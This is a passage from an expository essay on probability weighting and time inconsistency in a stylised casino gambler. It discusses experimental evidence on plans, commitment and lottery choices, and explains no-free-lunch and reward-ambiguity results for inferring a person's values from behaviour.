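An analyst can also leave the casino and ask the gambler to choose between simple lotteries. This removes his plans from the problem, along with any mistakes he makes about his later behaviour. With the main example's parameters, he values four lotteries as follows:

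| Prize, in stakes | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.840 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.855 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.761 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.927 |

He prefers 3 for sure to 4 with probability 0.8, but he prefers 4 with probability 0.2 to 3 with probability 0.25. Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters give the same two preferences.

No utility of money is consistent with both choices. We can set u(0) = 0 without affecting the choices. The first choice then requires u(3) > 0.8u(4). The second requires 0.2u(4) > 0.25u(3), and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.8u(4) > u(3), which contradicts the first. Unlike the other tests, this one does not depend on the shape of u, and both preferences hold by a wide margin.

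The second pair of lotteries is the first with every probability divided by four, hence the name common-ratio choices. Reaching a position in the casino also rescales the probabilities of the remaining outcomes by a common factor, so the lotteries directly test for the probability weighting that makes the gambler's plans unstable. They do not show whether he is naive, because a sophisticated gambler with the same weighting values them identically.

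An agent with linear utility could still make both choices if he disliked gambling as such. In the first pair, he would give up 0.2 stakes on average to avoid the risk if his dislike outweighed that loss. In the second pair, both options are risky, so the dislike applies equally to both and he takes the one with the higher average. A better test therefore uses only risky options. The gambler also prefers 3 with probability 0.9 to 4 with probability 0.72, though only narrowly, with values of 1.684 and 1.669. This preference conflicts with his choice in the second pair, as his choice in the first pair did, but a constant dislike of gambling cannot explain the conflict.

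Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey gave their participants a related set of choices, each between a lottery with two possible prizes and a sure payment equal to the lottery's average. The lotteries had averages of €30 or €50 and the same variance, but they differed in skewness. People tended to accept lotteries with a small chance of a large prize and reject those with a small chance of a very low one. A utility that curves downwards at first and upwards later could produce this pattern at one level of payment. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey argue that, to produce it at several levels, the point where the utility switches from curving downwards to curving upwards would have to move with the level of payment. A utility with several bends might fit a few such choices, much as a utility with a wiggle fitted the naive gambler's choices, but each added bend would make the explanation less credible.

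### Rewards that depend on the game

Each of these tests assumes that some part of the reward stays the same when the game changes. A defender of the reward account can deny this by saying that the gambler's rewards in a six-round evening differ from those in a five-round one, that roulette has its own pleasures, and that a prize of 4 is worth more when it was unlikely. The earlier construction, which rewards the gambler's own choices, then works separately for each game and each pair of lotteries, so no set of choices, in any number of games, can contradict an account that lets rewards vary in this way.

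An analyst who allows such rewards can't use choices in one game to predict choices in another. Watching the gambler in the five-round and six-round casinos tells the analyst nothing about what he would do with seven rounds. The weighting account uses the same three numbers for all of these games, so it can turn out to be wrong. The experiment with the ten-second assets shows that one common form of the account is wrong.

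Some dependence on the game is reasonable, however. In the theory that Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey propose, people pay more attention to a result the more it differs from what they would get by stopping now. They show that such a person with current wealth x starts gambling exactly when an expected-utility agent would whose utility for ending with z is

[v(z) − v(x)] × σ(v(z), v(x)).

Here v is an ordinary utility of money, and σ measures how much the difference attracts attention. (This is not the σ used above for the variability of wealth.) The utility changes with x, so a person who keeps reconsidering does not behave like one time-consistent agent throughout. But v and σ are the same in every game, which restricts his behaviour. For example, because σ is bounded, he won't start if the odds are bad enough. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey also ran a second experiment, in which stopping depended on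 what other options were available, as their theory predicts. By contrast, they note that another model, cautious expected utility, can fit almost any stopping behaviour, including never stopping.

A defender of the reward account could likewise let rewards depend on one or two stated features of the game, such as the number of rounds left. The revised account would pass both the starting-position test and the six-round test, and it would still predict that the common-ratio choices cannot occur. The weighting account needs a similar restriction. If an analyst chooses a new weighting function for each game to fit the people who stop, the weighting account predicts no more than the reward account does.

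## Comparing stated plans and demand for commitment with actual play

A defender of the reward account can let the gambler's rewards vary from game to game, but this does not help with a comparison within a single game. An analyst can make such a comparison by asking the gambler on arrival what he intends to do and then watching what he does.

In the main example, the naive weighter announces a loss-exit plan and then follows a gain-exit strategy. The time-consistent agent with the matching rewards also follows the gain-exit strategy, but announces it correctly beforehand. Comparing stated plans with actual play therefore distinguishes the two agents, even though their play is identical.

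Plans do not distinguish a sophisticated weighter from a time-consistent agent, since both keep to them. The analyst can separate these two by offering to sell them a way of binding themselves to a plan:

| Gambler | Announced plan | Pays to be held to a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Naive weighter | differs from his play | no |
| Sophisticated weighter | matches his play | yes |
| Time-consistent expected-utility agent | matches his play | no |

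Some naive weighters are harder than others to identify by comparing their plans with their play. The mild weighter with α = 0.5, λ = 1.2 and δ = 0.9 departs from his plan only at (4, −4), which he reaches on one evening in 16. Others both plan and play gain-exit strategies, so the labels match and the analyst has to compare plan and play position by position.

### Traders who had to file exit limits

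In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025) compared plans with actions at an online brokerage and in a series of experiments. Their 2023 working paper gives the details.

The brokerage data cover 187,521 traders in more than 150 countries between June 2013 and August 2015. Most of them bet on exchange rates with borrowed money, and the median position lasted 3.6 hours. The brokerage required traders to set a loss limit and a gain limit for every position, and it closed the position automatically if either was reached. Traders could later move either limit or close the position by hand, so the data show both their initial plans and any departures from them.

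Heimer and colleagues call a plan loss-exit if the loss limit is closer to the purchase price than the gain limit, and gain-exit if the gain limit is closer. The usual plan was loss-exit for 46% of traders and gain-exit for 32%. The other 22% usually kept the brokerage's default, which set the two limits at equal distances.

Traders then acted against their initial plans. When a position was losing, they most often moved the loss limit farther away. When it was winning, they most often closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit. Counting the borrowed money, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit, but by the time it closed, the loss limit was 5.46 points larger. The opening limits implied returns with a slight positive skew (0.3), meaning a longer tail of gains, but actual returns had a strong negative skew (−3.29).

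These traders had real money at stake, but other explanations could also fit the data. They knew they could move the limits, so some may have set a tight loss limit without meaning to keep it. A falling price can also change what a trader expects the price to do next. An early draft, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2020), mentions such beliefs as a possible alternative explanation and gives this as a reason for running experiments.

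### Experiments with binding plans

Across all the experiments there were 2,621 participants. For the main one, Heimer and colleagues recruited 295 people online and offered them fair coin flips for 50 cents each. They assigned people at random to three treatments:

- **One-Shot:** 97 people could take a single flip.
- **Sequential:** 99 people could take up to 26 flips, one at a time, and stop whenever they liked.
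- **Hard Plan:** 99 people faced the same 26 flips, but first set a gain limit and a loss limit and then decided whether to enter. The limits were binding.

Barberis found that Tversky and Kahneman's median subject would enter at 26 rounds. In the Hard Plan treatment, 94 of 99 people entered (95%), compared with 81 of 99 (82%) in the Sequential treatment. Entry in the One-Shot treatment was at least 20 percentage points lower than in either.

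Of the 94 people who entered with a binding plan, 84.0% had chosen a loss-exit plan and 7.4% a gain-exit plan. Their average gain limit was $7.99 and their average loss limit was $4.20. The limits in the Hard Plan treatment implied that people would be 12 percentage points more likely to continue beyond round three if they had won the first flip than if they had lost it. In the Sequential treatment, people were instead 27 points less likely to continue after a win.

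The planned limits implied a loss 48.6% of the time and a gain 39.5% of the time. But in actual play, 35.8% of people lost and 48.1% gained, and the losses tended to be larger. The negative skew of actual results is only marginally significant on its own, but the difference between the planned and actual distributions is clearer (p = 0.018).

Different people did the planning and the playing. This keeps planning from influencing play, but the comparison then depends on the two groups being alike. Random assignment made them comparable at the start. Fewer people then entered the Sequential treatment, so the entrants could still differ. Heimer and colleagues therefore assumed that everyone who stayed out would have chosen a loss-exit plan, and removed that many loss-exit planners from the other group. The difference between planned and actual play remained after this adjustment.

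Another experiment, with 149 people, compared each person's plan with their actual play. Participants set limits before learning whether these would be binding. Among those with non-binding limits who reached one, 80.7% kept gambling past it. The weighting account predicts this at loss limits, but at gain limits it predicts that people will leave early.

#### Is it the skew that attracts people?

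According to the weighting account, people enter because a loss-exit plan gives them a small chance of a large win. Heimer and colleagues tested this without a sequence of choices. They built one lottery with the skew of the planned results and another with the skew of the actual results. They then let 148 new participants choose either lottery or a sure payment. Of these, 76.4% took a lottery, and 77.0% of those who did chose the one resembling the plans. Heimer and colleagues describe the first figure as close to entry in the Hard Plan treatment, but it is nearer to the 82% in the Sequential treatment. The second figure matters more here because it indicates that people whose gambling produces negative skew mostly prefer positive skew when they can choose it directly.

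How the question is asked also matters. In another experiment, 160 people played one round and then stated the most they were willing to lose and to gain in total, including the result of that round. They had the same options as in the Sequential treatment. Yet whether they had won or lost that round, they set gain limits two to three times as large as their loss limits, and their final results were positively skewed. The weighting account is consistent with this result because a naive gambler who is asked for limits makes a new plan. In the main example, the gambler who is one stake down after three rounds also plans to leave if he falls further. Heimer and colleagues use the result to argue that the plan is the better guide to a person's welfare, which is a separate question from what he will do.

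#### The models that Heimer and colleagues reject

Heimer and colleagues derive several theories' predictions for their experiment and conclude that cumulative prospect theory fits best. Expected utility fails because it predicts that people play as they planned, even if they have a taste for skewness. Rank-dependent utility, which weights probabilities but has no reference point, can predict that people break their plans, but it fails because it does not make both the plan and the play depend on whether the person has won or lost.

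Present bias predicts that people would not enter, and that most who did would not change course according to their results. Loss aversion combined with infrequent checking is a common explanation of why people accept repeated bets, but it works only for bets that are profitable on average. Heimer and colleagues also reject a theory in which people fail to foresee that their reference point will move, and a version of prospect theory in which people judge each flip separately from their earlier results.

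A time-consistent agent whose rewards can vary freely from round to round is not on this list. One such agent could match the play in the Sequential treatment, and another could match the limits in the Hard Plan treatment, but the same agent cannot do both unless his rewards depend on whether a limit binds him. A defender could claim that people enjoy a flip less, or more, when a limit binds them, but would have to explain why a binding limit makes people want to stop after losses and continue after wins.

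### Barberis's casino in a laboratory

Nabil (2024) tested Barberis's five-round casino directly in *Navigating Risk*, a doctoral thesis at Lancaster University. Seventy-one students earned £10 in a counting task and then gambled £2 a flip. They marked on a diagram where they planned to leave, played eight evenings, and then repeated this with an offer of commitment.

Nabil first found by simulation that choices in the casino could not reveal a gambler's α, δ and λ. Only 33 of 801 distinct plans are the best for any of Barberis's 8,000 parameter triples, so each of those 33 is best for about 242 triples on average. Plans can therefore reveal that a gambler is naive, but they leave his exact preferences largely unknown. Nabil instead estimated the parameters from separate lottery choices.

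With those estimates, the naive model fitted 56 students better and the sophisticated model 15. These labels are rough, since on average the better model predicted only 70% of a student's choices. The estimates also implied that only 35 of the 56 naive students and 2 of the 15 sophisticated ones would enter. Students actually entered about 98% of the time, perhaps because people who have come to a laboratory to gamble want to gamble.

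The reversal was weaker than in Heimer and colleagues' experiment. Without commitment, 80% of the students labelled naive announced a loss-exit plan. Of these, 45% then left more often when ahead, and 35% left more often when behind, as planned. Most students departed from their plan at least once (79% of those labelled naive and 67% of those labelled sophisticated).

Ebert and Voigt's participants kept to their plans much better, following them in about 86% of their choices. Nabil points out that they could see their plan while they played, whereas his students could not. He suggests that seeing a plan works as a mild form of commitment. Some of his students may simply have forgotten what they had marked. A forgetful gambler with stable preferences would break his plans too, so an analyst who wants to detect changing preferences should keep the plan on display.

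### When a changed choice has an innocent explanation

People can also change their minds for good reasons. Strack and Taubinsky's *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (2021) shows how much such reasons can explain. Their main example comes from an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in which about half of the participants chose a healthy snack for the following week, but only about 20% chose one when the day came. Many economists treat this as a standard case of time inconsistency.

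Suppose instead that a person sometimes feels gorged on the day, with probability 0.2, and then prefers the healthy snack by 5 units of utility. Otherwise she prefers the unhealthy one by 1. If she does not know in advance how she will feel, the healthy snack is better on average by

0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2,

so she orders it. Let 38% of people be in this position, while the other 62% already know how they will feel. Then 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50%, order the healthy snack in advance, and 20% choose it on the day. About 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way. Yet everyone in the example is time-consistent and maximises expected utility.

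Strack and Taubinsky's first theorem generalizes this to single-peaked preferences, where the options lie along a line and a person likes an option less the farther it is from her favourite in either direction. (Preferences over two options are always single-peaked.) The analyst knows how the person ranks all the options in advance and the exact probability of each later ranking. Even with this information, the analyst can reject time-consistent expected utility only if she prefers x to y in advance and later prefers y to x with probability one. If there is any chance that she will still prefer x, she might then prefer it strongly enough to justify the plan. The analyst can't rule this out, because the probabilities don't measure how strongly she prefers one option to another.

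Estimates of time inconsistency are correspondingly fragile. In another of their examples, an agent divides a task between two dates. In advance she chooses an even split, but when the first date arrives she does only 45% of the work then, on average. The analyst knows the exact distribution of her choices and knows that doing a share x of the work costs x^γ, multiplied by a random shock for each date. The estimate of β, her present bias, depends on what she learned between the two decisions:

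| Assumption about the cost shocks | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and alike; she learns both | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Independent; she learns only the first | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Independent; she learns only the second | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Second shock responds weakly to the first; she learns the first | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Second shock responds strongly to the first; she learns the first | 1.53 | 8.17 |

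Every row fits the same data perfectly. Researchers usually make the assumption in the first row, but Strack and Taubinsky see no reason to think it more plausible than the others. The analyst's precise estimate therefore depends on an assumption she cannot check, as with hidden payoffs in timing data.

#### What counts as news to a gambler

Strack and Taubinsky do not discuss gambling, so applying their theorem to the casino is an inference. The snack order could not depend on how the person would feel, but the gambler's plan already depends on his results. If he announced that he would leave after losing the first flip, he had already allowed for that loss. A time-consistent gambler needs some other news to justify staying, such as a friend's arrival or the discovery that he is less tired than he expected.

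If such news is possible, the snack example applies here too. Suppose the gambler discovers, once inside, that he prefers a loss-exit rule by 5 units of utility on one evening in five and a gain-exit rule by 1 unit on the others. He will announce a loss-exit plan every evening and break it on 80% of them. Under this assumption, even the finding that 80.7% of participants overrode their limits does not strictly refute the reward account.

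To explain the usual reversal, however, the news must make the gambler want to stay when he is losing and leave when he is winning. Tiredness would not do this, because it would make him leave in either case. The news must also have this effect on most evenings, while on a few evenings he has a much stronger wish to do the opposite. It is hard to see what this news could be in a short online experiment where people know the odds and nothing happens except coin flips. It is much easier to see at the brokerage, where prices move and traders read the news. The experiments are therefore better evidence against the reward account than the far more extensive trading data.

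The naive weighter without random shocks breaks his plan every time. Before the last round, even this does not prove that he is time-inconsistent, because "play" covers several ways of continuing. A time-consistent gambler could prefer leaving to every fixed way of continuing and still always play, if each evening he learned of a different good way to continue. In the last round he has no later choices, so this explanation is unavailable. The mild weighter who plans to leave at (4, −4) but plays whenever he gets there is therefore a clear case of a reversal with probability one.

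Such a reversal would reject time-consistent expected utility, but it would not by itself establish probability weighting. A gambler might also depart from his plan because he wrongly expected a loss to put him off gambling. Strack and Taubinsky count such mistaken forecasts as violations of time-consistent expected utility, so the reward account fails here too, but for a reason unrelated to decision weights. The case for weighting depends more on Heimer and colleagues' other evidence, especially that people are more willing to enter a long sequence than to take one flip, and that they choose the positively skewed lottery.

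#### Measuring how much he prefers each option

Strack and Taubinsky also give conditions under which an analyst can measure time inconsistency. The person must value some good whose worth to him doesn't change with anything he learns between the two decisions. The value of this good must simply add to the value of the options, and the analyst must know how it depends on the amount. At each decision, she asks how much of the good he would give up to get the option he prefers.

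In the example, a person chooses between a healthy and an unhealthy snack, and her preference is measured by how much of a small sum of money, due to her later, she would give up to get the one she prefers. In advance, she would give up $1 for the healthy snack. On the day, there is a 0.2 probability that she would give up $5 for the healthy snack and a 0.8 probability that she would give up $1 for the unhealthy one. If she were time-consistent, the average amount she would give up for the healthy snack on the day, counting money given up for the unhealthy one as negative, would equal the $1 she would give up in advance. The average is only 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20, so she is inconsistent even though she does not reverse her choice every time.

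Money is an awkward measure of a gambler's demand for commitment, because he may combine it with his winnings. Minutes of dull work a month later might be a better measure. The analyst could ask him on arrival how many minutes he would work to make sure that he leaves if he loses the first flip. She would ask again after he has lost it, counting the minutes as negative if he would now work to stay. If he is time-consistent, the average of his later answers over many evenings should equal his first answer. She should specify in advance how he would continue if he stayed, so that "stay" means the same thing each time.

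### Paying for commitment

Neither a fully naive gambler nor a time-consistent expected-utility agent will pay to have his plan enforced, because the naive gambler expects to keep to it anyway and the time-consistent agent really will. A sophisticated probability weighter may pay a good deal. With the main example's parameters, he would stay out of an ordinary five-round casino but would pay at least $3.50 to enter one that held him to his best plan, even if he counted the fee as part of his losses. In simulations of their own experiment, Heimer and colleagues find that sophisticated agents would pay up to 166% of one round's stake for commitment.

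The limits have to prevent the gambler from leaving early as well as from staying too long. Suppose the casino makes him leave wherever he planned to leave, but also lets him leave early. The naive gambler of the main example then leaves after a first loss, and after two wins he plays once more and leaves. On arrival, he values this evening at 0.129, compared with −0.710 without the limit and 0.337 if he followed his whole plan. A fully sophisticated gambler foresees that he would leave after the first win, so the evening would be a single flip, and he chooses not to enter. His lack of interest in a loss limit would therefore not show that he has no self-control problem.

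Entry was 82% without binding limits and 95% with them, a difference that Heimer and colleagues interpret as demand for commitment. Neither a fully naive agent nor a time-consistent one should find the limits attractive, so some participants seem to have foreseen that they would not follow their plans. Further tests did not support two other explanations, since entry stayed at about 95% when participants read that no plan could raise their average winnings, and when they decided whether to enter before making a plan.

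However, people were about equally willing to enter when they could override the limits. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment", in which people know that they need help but overestimate how much a non-binding limit will provide. Alternatively, a question about limits may bring an attractive plan to mind, which would raise entry even among people who don't want to bind themselves. Charging for binding limits while offering non-binding ones for free would help separate these explanations.

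Nabil also offered commitment for free, and 59 of his 71 students took it, including 79% of those labelled naive. He concludes that most people are "quasi-naive", aware of their inconsistency but still unable to avoid it. Partial awareness is plausible, but fully naive and time-consistent students would also have no reason to refuse a free device, since both expect to follow their plans anyway. The device also could not enforce the part of a loss-exit plan that requires playing on after a win, because it let students leave early. Among those labelled naive, 59% did so at least once, as did 80% of those labelled sophisticated.

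Even willingness to pay for commitment has other explanations. Some people find resisting temptation unpleasant and would pay to stay away from the casino table even though they would not have gambled there. Strack and Taubinsky's definition of time-consistent expected utility excludes such people. They also warn that take-up is a coarse measure. Careless people accept commitments they do not need, while people who expect important news refuse commitments that would otherwise help them. In the effort experiments they examine, combining demand for commitment with changed choices can narrow the range of possible values of β but not identify a single one. Among people who accept commitment, the analyst still does not know how much of each change in choice was due to news.

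This problem is smaller in a casino where the coin tosses are the only uncertainty, because a plan that covers every result leaves little need for flexibility. A gambler who pays to be bound to such a plan probably expects his later preferences to conflict with it, but the payment does not show that probability weighting causes the conflict.

### What repeated visits could show

A naive gambler who comes back every week can notice that he never follows his plans. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) models this kind of learning. The gambler first plays naively and observes what he does at every position. On the next visit, he chooses the best action at each position, assuming he will behave everywhere else as he did last time. He then repeats the process with his new behaviour.

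In a game of T rounds, he becomes fully sophisticated after at most T − 1 such lessons. A naive and a sophisticated gambler make the same choice in the last round because there are no later choices to mispredict. After one lesson, the gambler correctly predicts his last-round choices, so he also makes the sophisticated choice in the round before. Each further lesson corrects his choice in at least one earlier round.

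The first lesson can change whether he enters. The gambler of the main example stays out once he expects to play as he actually does. In Hu and Zhou's five-round example with α = 0.9, δ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, the gambler also stops entering after one lesson, and he is fully sophisticated after two. With weaker probability weighting (δ = 0.9) and α = 0.5, he is fully sophisticated after one.

Changes in entry with experience offer another way to tell the two accounts apart. A time-consistent gambler has always followed his plans, so he cannot learn from experience that he abandons them. If a gambler enters less often as he gains experience, that is some evidence for the probability-weighting account, but he may also have run out of money or grown bored. The analyst could then offer to hold him to a plan of his choice. A probability weighter who has learned that he abandons his plans should return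 and pay for this commitment, whereas a bored gambler should not.

Real learning is likely to be slower than in the model, because a real gambler sees only one path in an evening, while Hu and Zhou's gambler observes his whole stopping rule at once. Nabil found no relation between how many evenings a student had played and how often he broke his plan, though each student played only eight evenings in a row without commitment. At the brokerage, experience did not appear to change the traders' preference for loss-exit plans either. Nabil suggests that people notice their broken plans but believe the next time will be different. If so, a gambler can go on entering for years with plans he won't keep, so steady attendance is not evidence that he is time-consistent.

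## What no-free-lunch results imply for inferring the gambler's values

Announced plans, extra rounds and separate lotteries can each distinguish a naive gambler who weights probabilities from a time-consistent agent whose rewards are suitably restricted. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of behaviour reveals what a person wants unless the analyst assumes something about how that person makes choices. They call this a no-free-lunch result, after theorems showing that no learning method beats the others on every possible problem. The theorem is consistent with the tests because it allows any way of choosing, while the tests compare only these two kinds of agent.

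### Planners, rewards and compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The reward assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner contains all the person's good reasoning and biases, and it turns a reward into a policy π. For the gambler, the policy is a stopping rule. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π. The analyst already knows the odds and the whole of π, so watching the gambler for longer cannot help her.

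Their first theorem has two parts:

1. For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.
2. For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward R with p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward. Then p(R) = π for the given R. The second part only restates what it means for p to be able to produce π.

The proof is very short, but it holds because a planner that ignores its reward is still a valid function, and nothing in the gambler's record excludes it. The second part also shows that a record can count against a planner only if the person does something the planner never produces under any reward the analyst allows.

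For the naive gambler of the main example, the compatible pairs include these:

| Planner | Reward | What he wants |
|---|---|---|
| Naive weighter with α = 0.95, δ = 0.5, λ = 1.5 | The money he leaves with | More money |
| Time-consistent expected-utility maximiser | The matching round-by-round rewards | To play at some positions and leave at others |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what he does, 0 otherwise | To act as he acts |
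| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what he does, 0 otherwise | To act differently, which he never manages |
| Ignores its reward and follows his stopping rule | 0 everywhere, or anything else | Nothing, or anything |
| Naive weighter with the sign of the reward reversed | Minus the money he leaves with | To lose money |

All six pairs give the same choices at all 15 positions. The last pair is built by a method that works for any planner p. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then acts as p would. Applying −p to −R reverses the sign twice, so it gives the same policy as applying p to R.

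### How much a wrong choice can cost

Suppose a helper decides for the gambler when to play and when to leave. A policy's regret is the best expected reward the gambler could have had minus the expected reward the policy gives him. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever policy the helper picks, its regret under some reward is at least half the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward.

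This is because every reward has an opposite. Let M be the worst possible regret, reached by following the policy "bad" under the reward R, for which the policy "best" is optimal. Let V be expected reward under R. If R is the true reward, the helper's policy falls short by V(best) − V(helper). If −R is the true reward, it falls short by at least V(helper) − V(bad), because "bad" earns that much more under −R. These two differences add up to M, so the helper's regret is at least M/2 under one of the two rewards.

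Suppose each of the casino's five flips is worth between −1 and 1 to the gambler, and leaving is worth 0. The worst possible regret is 5, which occurs if the helper keeps out a gambler who values every flip at 1, or makes one who values every flip at −1 play all five rounds. The safest policy is to toss a coin once to decide whether he plays all five rounds or none. This limits the expected regret to 2.5, the lowest limit any policy can guarantee.

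This is a worst case. A helper with any idea of what gamblers are like can expect to do better, but she would have to get that idea from somewhere other than the policy.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

The usual answer to a no-free-lunch theorem is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They argue that this preference still fails to select the reasonable pair, meaning one that fits human judgements about when people are being rational.

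The argument starts from the simplest compatible pair of planner and reward. A short instruction that applies the planner to the reward produces the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into a planner that ignores its reward, or into a reward of 1 for following the policy. The descriptions of these degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than that of the simplest pair.

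In the five-round casino, degenerate pairs are much shorter than either of the two accounts. One rule, "from round three on, leave unless you are behind", generates all 15 of the gambler's choices. The weighting account needs a value function, a weighting function, three parameters and a search through plans. The rule can fail in other games. In a six-round evening, for example, the gambler plays on after three wins. But a degenerate pair can reuse the weighting account's model. Its planner works out what a naive weighter who wanted money would do, and does that whatever its own reward is. This pair makes the same predictions as the weighting account in every game, and its program is longer by a line or so.

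To conclude that simplicity points away from the reasonable pair, one also has to show that the reasonable pair is more complex than these. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. They point out that a full account of human bias has to explain many details, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also argue that dividing a policy into planner and reward involves choices that the policy does not determine.

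Tversky and Kahneman's median subject, for example, refuses their die game, which pays 50 cents on average. If his reward is money, then loss aversion belongs to the planner, and refusing is a mistake. If his reward is v(x), so that losing an amount really is worse for him than winning it is good, the game is worth −1.23 on average even with the true probabilities, and he is right to refuse. His choices are the same either way. People also disagree about whether such choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a close relative of the common-ratio choices. Participants differed over which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

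I find this part of the argument weaker than the rest. A reasonable pair contains more information than the policy, but so does every other way of generating the policy, and the reasonable pair could still be the shortest of them. Philosophers and economists have failed to find it, but a short pair could also be hard to find. The same reasoning also seems to imply that simplicity cannot help physicists separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions, which few physicists would accept.

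Even if the reasonable pair is the simplest, the sign-reversed pair is only a few instructions longer. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a reversal that takes ten bits makes the reversed pair about a thousand times less likely. The number of bits depends on the programming language, however. In a language with a shorter command for "minimise" than for "maximise", the odds could favour the gambler who wants to lose. A language could even use the single symbol 0 for the reasonable pair and require a very long program for every other pair. The lengths that two languages assign differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. More data would not change these odds, because both pairs predict the same data.

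Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time along with its length. The planner that ignores its reward does just as well on this measure, because it only has to compute the policy.

### What the tests establish

Each test in the last two sections compares restricted families of pairs. The weighting family contains naive weighters who want money, with a few adjustable parameters. The reward family contains time-consistent agents whose rewards meet some condition, such as depending only on final winnings. Each family can produce only some records, so a record can rule one out. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns the family of all pairs, which can produce every record.

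The no-free-lunch result also applies to the gambler's plans. We can include them by adding a move at the start of the evening in which he announces what he will do, so that his policy covers the announcement as well as the flips. A planner that ignores its reward can announce a loss-exit plan and then follow a gain-exit strategy. So can a time-consistent agent who gets a reward of 1 for announcing a loss-exit plan, perhaps because he likes to sound prudent. A mismatch between plan and play is therefore evidence against the reward account only if we assume that he has no such motive.

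The table lists the assumption that each test depends on, leaving exact ties aside:

| Observed behaviour | What it rules out | Assumption it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Plays at (2, 2) and leaves after the next flip, whether he wins or loses it, but refuses the same flip at (4, 2) | Every reward on final winnings | He counts his winnings from the same starting point at both positions, and the round itself doesn't matter to him |
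| Leaves at (3, 3) with five rounds; with six, plays there and leaves after the next flip | Every round-by-round reward that is the same on both evenings | Announcing a sixth round doesn't change the rewards in earlier rounds |
| Keeps gambling as the odds get worse | Every utility of money that is not steep enough | He gets no pleasure from gambling that grows with the losses |
| Prefers 3 for sure to 4 with probability 0.8, but 4 with probability 0.2 to 3 with probability 0.25 | Every utility of money | A prize is worth the same to him however likely it was |
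| Announces a loss-exit plan and follows a gain-exit strategy | Time-consistent agents | He answers sincerely and learns nothing important in between |
| Pays to be held to his plan | Fully naive agents and time-consistent agents | Being bound is neither pleasant nor a relief from temptation |

Some of these assumptions are riskier than others. I would trust the common-ratio test most, since the preferences it relies on hold by a wide margin and it is hard to believe that someone values $40 more because it was unlikely.

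Even if the weighting account passes every test and predicts the gambler well, the model in which he wants to lose money and has the opposite biases predicts him equally well. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a 2026 review of how researchers model people's choices of routes and activities, likewise notes that two methods can generate one policy while giving the reward different meanings. To infer the gambler's values, the analyst has to assume that he prefers more money to less. Almost anyone would grant her that assumption, and it eliminates four of the six pairs listed earlier, but she still can't tell from it whether his loss aversion is a bias or part of what he wants.

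### Ambiguity when the planner is known

Suppose the analyst somehow knows the planner exactly. The reward can still be ambiguous, and how much this matters depends on the planner.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* states that the behaviour of a noisy but time-consistent agent determines its reward only up to a "potential", a number that can be chosen freely for each state. The potential moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing which action is better. A helper who faces the same environment and discounts the future as the agent does can use any reward that fits the behaviour, because all such rewards have the same best plan.

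Skalse and Abate show that this reassurance fails for agents with other kinds of discounting. Their noisy naive agent calculates the value Q of each action, assuming he will follow his current best plan afterwards, and chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β measures how reliably he picks the better action. Subtracting the same number from every action's Q in a state leaves these probabilities unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that the agent's choices determine the reward except for changes that shift Q in this way, which they call naive potential shaping.

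Their gym example, with the same discounting as before, shows why it matters. Compare their reward with another that I have constructed to match it:

| | Joining | Exercising | Later benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Matching reward | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Going home is worth 0 under both rewards. Under the original reward, joining has a Q-value of 1 at home, and exercising has a Q-value of −1 at the gym. The matching reward gives the same two Q-values. Exercising is worth −1 + 0, and joining is worth 1 because the agent plans to go home afterward. With β = 1, both agents join 73% of the time and, once at the gym, exercise 27% of the time.

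Suppose a helper thinks later rewards should count in full. Under the original reward, joining and exercising is worth 13, so she should encourage the agent to exercise. Under the matching reward, he likes being a member and gets nothing from exercise, so the best plan is to join and go home. She cannot work out from any record of his visits which reward he has. A time-consistent agent who did not discount would not cause this problem, because moving his benefit of 30 to the moment of exercise would give exercising a reward of 14 and leave the best plan the same.

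Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment with a bounded number of steps, for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour in the observed agent but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discounter and the observed agent discount the first step equally.

#### The same problem with probability weighting

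Skalse and Abate leave prospect theory to future work, and nobody seems to have proved a corresponding theorem for it since. A single bet is enough to show that the problem exists, however. Suppose a bet wins with probability 0.1, and the analyst knows that the gambler weights probabilities with δ = 0.5. The win then gets a decision weight of 0.198 and the loss a weight of 0.593, which is exactly three times as much. If the win is worth g to him and the loss costs him l, he values the bet at

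0.198 × (g − 3l).

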